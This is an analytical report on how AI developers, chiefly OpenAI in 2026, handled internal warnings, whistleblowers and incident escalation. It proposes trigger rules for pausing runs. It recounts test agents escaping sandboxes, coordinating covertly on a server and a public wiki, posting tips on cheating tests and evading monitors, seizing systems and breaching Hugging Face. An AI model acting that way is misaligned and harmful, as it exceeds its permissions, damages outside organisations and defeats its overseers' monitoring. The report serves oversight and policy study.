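Before SB 53, section 1102.5 of California's labour code already barred retaliation against employees who report a violation of law to the government or within their company, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. AI staff therefore most need extra protection for reporting dangers that break no law, which are common in a field with few specific rules.

Federal law can discourage staff from using an internal channel. AIWI cites Digital Realty, a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation if they report only within their company and not to the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. An employee who tells only Compliance may therefore have less legal protection than one who also tells the government.

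AIWI also suggests that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation, citing research which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is weak evidence of a higher risk. Transformer's writer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all had tried an official channel before approaching the press or legislators. If that is typical, internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting elsewhere.

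The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI staff under federal law. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with some support from both parties, but Congress had not enacted it by late January 2026. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that much would depend on how a federal law defined risk. A law focused on public health might cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen but leave out one that manipulates people.

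In December 2025, Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term, partly because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI.

European law gives whistleblowers more leverage. OpenAI's policy summarises the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive in an appendix. The directive protects current staff, former employees, contractors, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. It may also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the company or an authority has failed to act within the legal time limit, or when the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A company that ignores a report therefore risks giving the whistleblower the right to publish it, and the prospect of that outside pressure helps make the internal channel work. The EU also opened a secure reporting tool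 for AI whistleblowers in November 2025.

The EU has separate rules for developers. They can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

### What the duties leave out

New York's act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a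 test designed to provoke it. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final act aligns some key definitions with California's.

The following invented events show where New York's line falls.

| Event | Critical safety incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
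| An AI agent leaves its test environment and reads files on another company's server, without deceiving its developer | No | It causes no injury, catastrophic damage or deception |
| A model hides its abilities in a test designed to provoke this | No | The act excludes such tests |
| A model switches off a monitor during ordinary work and hides the fact, but its developer sees no added risk of catastrophe | No | Deception alone is not enough |
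| The same happens with a model that could carry out a huge cyberattack unaided | Probably | The deception may show a materially higher risk |

In the last two cases, the duty to report depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Staff could lower that estimate in a meeting for the same reasons that the screening committee in the first section lowered its score for the cooling pump. Nuclear plant operators have less discretion, because they must report any condition that could have prevented a safety function, even if nothing went wrong. But a much wider definition of what AI developers must report could overwhelm a new state office with reports of bad behaviour that developers deliberately provoked in tests.

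Models that a company never releases receive less public scrutiny. In New York, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or testing. A developer that uses a model only for its own research doesn't have to publish a report. The incident rules still apply to such a model if its training used enough computing power, and the developer must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use to the state. But both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

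From 2028 the state will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, as it has made pilots, but it also removes the pressure of being named publicly, which companies faced in the press releases that Johnson studied.

A developer often has no duty to tell the government when an unreleased model misbehaves but hurts nobody, so whether anyone acts may depend on the developer's internal reporting channel. At OpenAI, a report of such an event would normally count as an AI safety concern, for which the policy sets no deadline.

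## What happened to internal warnings at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour nearly eight weeks before the company realised what its agents had done. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, which gives dates, and sometimes times, for decisions that companies rarely describe.

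### Fifty-five days

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. By 26 May, some of them had found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's chronology lists no action in response.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking skills and found that the agents being tested were using the server as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

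That advice is easier to defend than it looks, because a hacking test asks a model to find and exploit weaknesses, and a responder who sees the model scanning a network may conclude that the test is working. The same scan would have looked much stranger during a spreadsheet task. But the responders also knew that agents were cooperating through a channel nobody had set up for them, and the hacking test did not explain that.

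The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software's maker about the weakness. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

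The responders on 5 July quickly repaired a compromised server without being asked to by anyone outside the company, but they did not ask what had caused the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board eight days earlier.

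Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups that OpenAI brought in, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended.

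Stopping the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, might not have prevented it. OpenAI interrupted its tests on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why the agents kept looking for a way out. To do that, a person with authority needed to see the observations from May and June together.

OpenAI's account fits the sociologists' explanation of missed warnings better than it fits a deliberate choice. Nothing in it suggests that anyone weighed the danger to Hugging Face and decided to accept it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But the company has an interest in blaming ignorance, as General Motors did.

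The outside review offers little help in checking this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the decisions of late May, 27 June or 5 July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the reviewers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told her that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, which can end their access. METR, however, said that receiving about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning, set "an excellent precedent".

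### The alert and the announcement

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI says it did not connect the news with its own tests.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on accounts linked to the internal server. Responders began stopping the hacking test about five and a half hours later. By then, agents were taking control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the alert came from this activity rather than the attack on Hugging Face. While sorting through files the agents had left in an account on an outside service, responders found credentials belonging to Hugging Face, and they contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the name of an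 OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

The internal alert led OpenAI to stop the test and find the credentials. The alert would probably have led OpenAI to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had published nothing, since OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July to get the credentials replaced. Hugging Face's own investigation then confirmed the connection within a day.

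The public announcement seems to have contributed more to the disclosure than to the discovery. It had been online for three days before the alert and had not led OpenAI to look at its own agents. But OpenAI could not have kept its part quiet for long once the victim had described the break-in publicly and had evidence pointing to an OpenAI server.

OpenAI was also lucky to get the alert. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and no alarm had led OpenAI to stop it. The tool raised the alert only because other agents misbehaved six days later. Otherwise, Hugging Face's investigators might have reached OpenAI first.

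### A warning that reached executives

The signals of May and June seem not to have reached the people who could have acted on them. But months before the attack, two employees e-mailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times story of 29 September. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

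DT Next, an Indian news site, reports that the employees said OpenAI added no security measures after the e-mails. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, responded that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in its research.

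The reporters saw messages containing the warning, so employees almost certainly sent it. The claim that nothing followed relies on unnamed staff. The Times discloses in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's technical report partly supports the employees. The company had been checking its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly when staff used the models for coding and much less in research. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, which makes the new system look better. A day's notice also helps only if somebody stops the test, and nobody did so after the alert of 27 June.

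Scattered information might explain the earlier cases, but it cannot explain this one, because the right people read the warning and weighed it against a release date. A late release would have cost OpenAI money, while much of the harm from the escape fell on Hugging Face, which matches the economists' account of the worn valve. In the executives' defence, the e-mails were general requests for better monitoring and, as far as the Times reports, did not describe an agent that had already got out. Senior managers hear many requests for more safeguards, and few come with evidence of a particular failure.

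Reports from outsiders had similar trouble at intake. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, sent OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report sat untouched until he wrote to friends at the company and to its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who all responded. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500. A researcher without contacts at the company might have given up.

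In July, the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also passed messages through DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits there, many of them tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backups. Researchers linked to Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found the pages in late August and took them to Reuters.

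NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* carries the Reuters story of 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet about it while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack.

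OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and said companies needed to be more open about such events. It did not answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

OpenAI may have acted on its finding before disclosing it. According to Nolan's account of Nightingale's report, the agents' posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, the company's internal process dealt with the behaviour without outside pressure, and only the public disclosure required it.

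The two cases may have differed partly because OpenAI classified them differently. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. It regarded the wiki as an example of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and as similar to examples it had already published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, because only the Hugging Face attack clearly breached another company's security. A researcher who sees agents cheating in a test may treat it as a result to write up, but the wiki's moderator, who began deleting the pages in June, might have wanted to know where they came from.

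OpenAI had already had an easy opportunity to mention the wiki. Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of Congress, said that he and a colleague in Congress wrote to the company after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. The letter was outside pressure, but OpenAI could decline to answer it with few consequences, whereas it could not ignore a news story that named the site. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but did not confirm when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, a legal duty may have brought the facts to a regulator before the public knew them.

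### Incidents elsewhere

More cases followed in September. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors, who also criticise OpenAI, list an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites among the places that OpenAI's agents attacked. The New York Times covered the Australian case on 23 September. Koch's article does not give the date when OpenAI first learned of that case, so the length of any delay is unclear.

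Anthropic, Google and Meta have also revealed that their models left test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the Times story on the staff e-mails. The Times does not explain how Google and Meta found out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

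Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. A developer that reads about a rival's escaped agents has good reason to check its own old tests. Such a check is voluntary, but it is still partly a response to an outside event. It also suggests that the evidence was already in the test records and that nobody had looked for it.

### When to call the police

Staff at AI companies also raise concerns about what users do. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it (Israel National News, *OpenAI employees warned about Canada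 shooting suspect months ago*). OpenAI banned the account.

On 10 February 2026, the account's owner is believed to have killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. On 20 February, once the Journal had learned of it, the company confirmed that it had considered referring the account to the police in June 2025. In The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company says that it refers users to the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had found no imminent or credible planning in this case.

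The channel worked as its designers presumably intended. An automated system flagged the account, people read the messages, and the question reached leaders who could decide it. They applied a rule written in advance and took the lesser step of banning the user. Any failure lay in where the rule set its threshold or in how the leaders judged the messages against it.

That threshold is hard to judge from one terrible case. Suppose reviewers flag 1,000 accounts a year for violent fantasies, and one of those users later attacks somebody. A company that referred every account would send police to the homes of 999 people who were not going to hurt anyone, some of them children or people in distress. OpenAI gave privacy and the distress that police visits can cause as reasons for its high threshold. But it has not published how many accounts it flags or refers, so outsiders cannot tell how often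 it reports harmless users or misses dangerous ones. A company could send borderline cases to a threat assessment specialist before involving the police.

British Columbia has since sued OpenAI for not reporting the account, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The lawsuit gives every AI company a reason to report more users. It may also discourage companies from recording debates among worried staff, because those records can become evidence in court.

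### A model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that an AI developer will act on an internal warning is OpenAI's decision not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned a public release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

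Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past controls on its internet access and OpenAI stopped that training run. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then reviewed older records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access it had missed.

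Both decisions meant losing revenue from a finished model and giving rivals more time. The executives who answered the staff e-mails had treated a release date as fixed, but here the company gave up the date after researchers raised a concern about the model. No regulator had ordered it to, and as far as outsiders know, the model had not yet harmed a customer.

But OpenAI made these decisions under heavy outside scrutiny. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. According to The Next Web, 15 states had told the company to preserve evidence. A second escape, this time by a model on sale to the public, would have been far harder to excuse. The company also had commercial reasons for caution, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

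The case therefore shows that OpenAI's internal channel can stop a release, but not whether it would have done so a year earlier. OpenAI let a test continue after the alert of 27 June but stopped a training run after the escape of 20 September. Between those dates, the company had learned a lot about its agents, and the consequences of ignoring a warning had become more serious. Either change could explain the different responses. To tell which mattered, a researcher would need to see how OpenAI treats a similar warning once the investigations are over.

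### Three dismissals

About 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week before the dismissals, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

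| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | Nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Link to safety concerns | None | They had been pressing for models that people can monitor and for more outside review |
| Signal | Not an approved tool, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley |
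| Contact with outsiders | It already works with outside safety groups | Korbak's job included working with METR, and Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
| An executive's e-mail | The access itself was not a problem | Wang opened one message by mistake, reported it, and had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year before |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with its review of the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking anything to reporters.

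OpenAI's public statements about the firings, such as the one in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), do not identify any document or fact that the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot use them to decide between the two accounts. The company may well have had good grounds for firing them. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and an employee can raise serious safety concerns and also break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI may also have evidence that it cannot publish.

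How OpenAI has treated other employees would be more informative than either side's description of its motives. OpenAI's explanation becomes more convincing if it has also dismissed people who used Signal or disappearing messages with outsiders but had never raised a safety concern. If it only warned them, the researchers' suspicion becomes more convincing. OpenAI could show the records of such cases to an outside reviewer without making them public.

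The true reason may matter less to the remaining staff than the reason they believe. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees who can't tell which rule the researchers broke can't be sure they are following it, so the safest course is to say nothing to anyone. The written policy against retaliation doesn't help them much, since OpenAI says it did not retaliate.

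The dismissals also affected the link between staff and outside reviewers. Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face review and had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI later let METR and Redwood work inside the company as a pilot. They found many security weaknesses, and OpenAI blacked out nearly half of their final report, according to IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses. Outside reviewers who see only part of the evidence depend heavily on employees to tell them what to ask for.

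*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask him to protect whistleblowers. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and California's attorney general sued the company the same day. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the agreements partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

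### Signals, actions and disclosures

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the claim. The difference matters because a company that misses signs needs better triage, while one that ignores them needs a stronger reason to act. OpenAI's record includes both. OpenAI's leaders on 5 July seem to have missed the meaning of the message board, while the executives who received the e-mails understood the request and put the schedule first.

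The attorney general's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has found the same problem, and that it had published a detailed report and notified the organisations affected. These incidents could give an investigator the kind of sample that inquiries into disasters lack. If, for example, staff caught and contained 70 of them within a day, before anyone outside asked, the well-known cases would be exceptions. The public has seen dates for only a few of the incidents, so it cannot yet tell whether this is the case.

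The delays in the table run from the first internal signal to public disclosure, not to the point when OpenAI or Anthropic contained the problem. The table leaves out the Australian and US government websites, and the incidents at Google and Meta, because the dates of the first internal signals are not public. It also omits cases that a company noticed and fixed but never disclosed, so it cannot show how often internal warnings work.

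| Case | First internal signal | Internal action | Public disclosure | Delay | Apparent prompt for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge account | June 2025 | OpenAI banned the user but did not tell police | 20 February 2026 | About 8 months | The shooting and a Wall Street Journal report |
| Hugging Face attack | About 26 May 2026 | Staff let a test continue on 27 June, rebuilt a server on 5–6 July and began stopping the test on 19 July | 21 July 2026 | 56 days | OpenAI's own alert, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in |
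| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Unknown; the tests went back to April 2026 | Unknown | 30 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI had disclosed its own case nine days earlier |
| German wiki | Weeks before 4 September 2026, according to Reuters | Unconfirmed; posts stopped after visits linked to OpenAI | 5 September 2026 | Weeks | Reuters story |
| Agent reaching the internet during training | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training | By 25 September 2026 | About 5 days | OpenAI's own finding, during state investigations |
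| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | OpenAI cancelled the release | 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Its researchers' concerns, during state investigations |
| Staff e-mails about monitoring | Months before July 2026 | None, according to the staff | 29 September 2026 | Months | New York Times story |

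## Proposed escalation rules for AI developers, tested on real incidents

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted in August alongside its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to early warnings and that weak escalation had contributed to the Hugging Face attack. It promised rules specifying in advance what staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

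### Who may stop a run

OpenAI is adding a misalignment protocol to its existing incident response plan. The protocol has four parts:

- Severity triggers come with a set response for each level. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security controls.
- An escalation route governs how a finding from a monitor or an employee reaches triage and then more senior people.
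- Named owners are the teams that must join a response.
- Decision rights settle who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, arrange to notify affected parties and approve a restart.

A trigger for unauthorised coordination would have covered both what a team saw in late May and what responders found on 27 June. But OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it announced the protocol, and it did not name the people who would hold decision rights. A vaguely worded trigger would leave the screener as much discretion as the severity grid in the first section does.

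When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI already expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the activity stops even if nobody is sure the alert is real.

The rule could have made a difference on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 UTC. If responders had treated it as severe and failed to clear it, they would have had to pause the hacking tests at about 12:33, five hours before they began doing so. In those five hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, at 14:43, and at 15:59 they broke out of their container and took full control of the machine it ran on.

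The same rule might have failed on 27 June, because a hurried responder could have seen that the hacking test explained the scan and called the alert a false positive. OpenAI could prevent this by counting an alert as false only if the agent did not do what the monitor reported.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that use tools. The rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The monitors had not covered the July tests. They may also become less useful, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the reasoning of Astra, a later model, can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

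### Eight criteria and ten incidents

OpenAI has not shown how well its triggers would sort real cases. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their own criteria on real cases. These criteria are meant for governments, so "escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is needed.

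An assessor works through eight criteria in order. The first two filter out events that AI did not help cause and those in fields that existing rules exclude, such as military use. Under the third, the assessor immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Under the fourth, the assessor groups incidents that share a root cause and judges them together. The fifth covers the type of harm and its severity on a five-level scale. The last three cover whether containment needs several countries to act, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has exposed a fault that other systems may share.

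Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, then changed details such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
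| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's failure to alert police about a user who later attacked a school |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign. They worked less well on harm that builds up from many small cases. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak, but an assessor might rate any one image only 2 or 3. Grouping the images raised the total to "escalate". Yet the paper also reports that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category when the assessors used the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgement.

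The rules were even harder to apply to continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any harm would always be active, and staff would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. AI developers don't yet have the agreed definition of harm or the reliable baseline they would need to do this.

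They trace many of the gaps in current law to rules that apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see that thieves have copied its model's weights but be unable to see what they do with them. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox, whatever happens next.

The school shooting case shows a limit to using the framework to judge internal reporting channels. The assessors discarded the case because AI had not helped cause the attack and could only have helped detect it. Under the framework, a company's failure to pass on a warning therefore doesn't count as an AI incident in its own right. The ten test cases were also already notable enough to attract attention, so the test can't show how often the criteria would escalate something harmless.

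### A trigger table for May to July

The following table is an invented illustration, written with hindsight. It borrows two ideas from Gomez and colleagues, that some events should escalate before anyone is hurt and that repeated events with a common cause should count together.

| Level | Trigger | Who must hear | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control blocks an agent's attempt to exceed its permissions | The run's owner, within two working days | It continues |
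| 2 | Agents get past a control, for example by reaching the internet or messaging agents in other runs | A named safety lead, within an hour | It continues only if the safety lead approves within 24 hours |
| 3 | A second level 2 event on the same internal service within 60 days, or agents take over a company system or enter another organisation's | An executive outside the research team, at once | All runs using that service pause until the executive approves a written account of the cause |

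Applying it to the events at OpenAI requires separating what the agents did from what people or monitors noticed, because an undetected event can't trigger escalation. The levels below assume that staff knew only what OpenAI's account indicates they knew.

| Date | Event | Noticed then? | Level | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through a package server and fails | Apparently not | – | None |
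| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a file | Apparently not | – | None |
| About 26 May | A team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | Yes | 2 | None listed |
| 27 June | Responders find agents using the server to exchange messages and move through the network | Yes | 3 | The test continues |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the server | Yes | 3 | Rebuild; tests resume on 7 July |
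| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently not | – | None |
| 19 July | An alert leads responders to agents taking over OpenAI's infrastructure | Yes | 3 | Tests stop |

Under the proposed rules, the May event, counted as a single event, would have required a named person to decide whether to continue. The June event, the second on the same service, would have triggered the first compulsory pause on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June, so responders who had to explain the cause might have found the takeover within days instead of on 5 July.

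Better monitoring would have led to an earlier pause. If a monitor had caught the 12 May note, that would have been the first level 2 event, and the 26 May observations would have forced a pause 46 days before the break-in.

The result depends heavily on the 60-day window. The warnings of 26 May and 27 June were 32 days apart, so a 30-day window would have left the June warning at level 2 and delayed the first compulsory pause until 5 July. Someone writing the rule in April would have had no reason to prefer 60 days to 30. The result also depends on someone having recorded the May observation where the June responders could find it.

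False alarms are the main drawback. In guidance for outside developers, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, but it gives no rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer starts 1,000 runs over two months, each lasting ten days, or 10,000 run-days in total. Monitors raise 40 level 2 alerts, 10 real and 30 false. Each pause stops 20 runs for three days, a loss of 60 run-days.

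| Rule | Real alerts that force a pause | False alerts that force a pause | Run-days lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at the first alert | 10 | 30 | 1,800 (18%) |
| Pause at the second alert on the same service | 5 | 6 | 360 (3.6%) |

The second rule loses a fifth as much computing time, but it lets five real breaches continue unless the safety lead stops them. The breach in the 26 May warning would have been one of them. A developer that cannot give up 18 per cent of its computing time could apply the stricter rule only to its riskiest work. Hacking tests are an obvious candidate, though they would also produce many of the false alarms, because their agents are supposed to attack things.

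### When OpenAI tells the public

Stopping a run doesn't inform anyone outside the company. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a separate procedure for disclosing misalignment, including cases it does not regard as security incidents, such as the German wiki. Any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). The procedure has three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may require a wider safety review or notice to outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

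The cases with the most serious consequences for other people are therefore the least likely to have a deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Such cases take longer to investigate, but OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes. It disclosed its part in that attack a day after making the connection, though no such rule required it to.

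Several groups inside OpenAI can hold up a disclosure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs more investigation. Technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company can also delay releasing details for security or legal reasons, or to give another organisation time to fix a flaw.

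An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled may appeal to senior leadership. This helps if a middle manager is holding up the case. It would have helped less with the wiki, which OpenAI's leaders reportedly already knew about. Senior leaders have the final say on the appeal even though they may have made the original decision, and staff who remember the three dismissals may hesitate to appeal.

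OpenAI published six reports along with the procedure. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. One report covered the agents' message board. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

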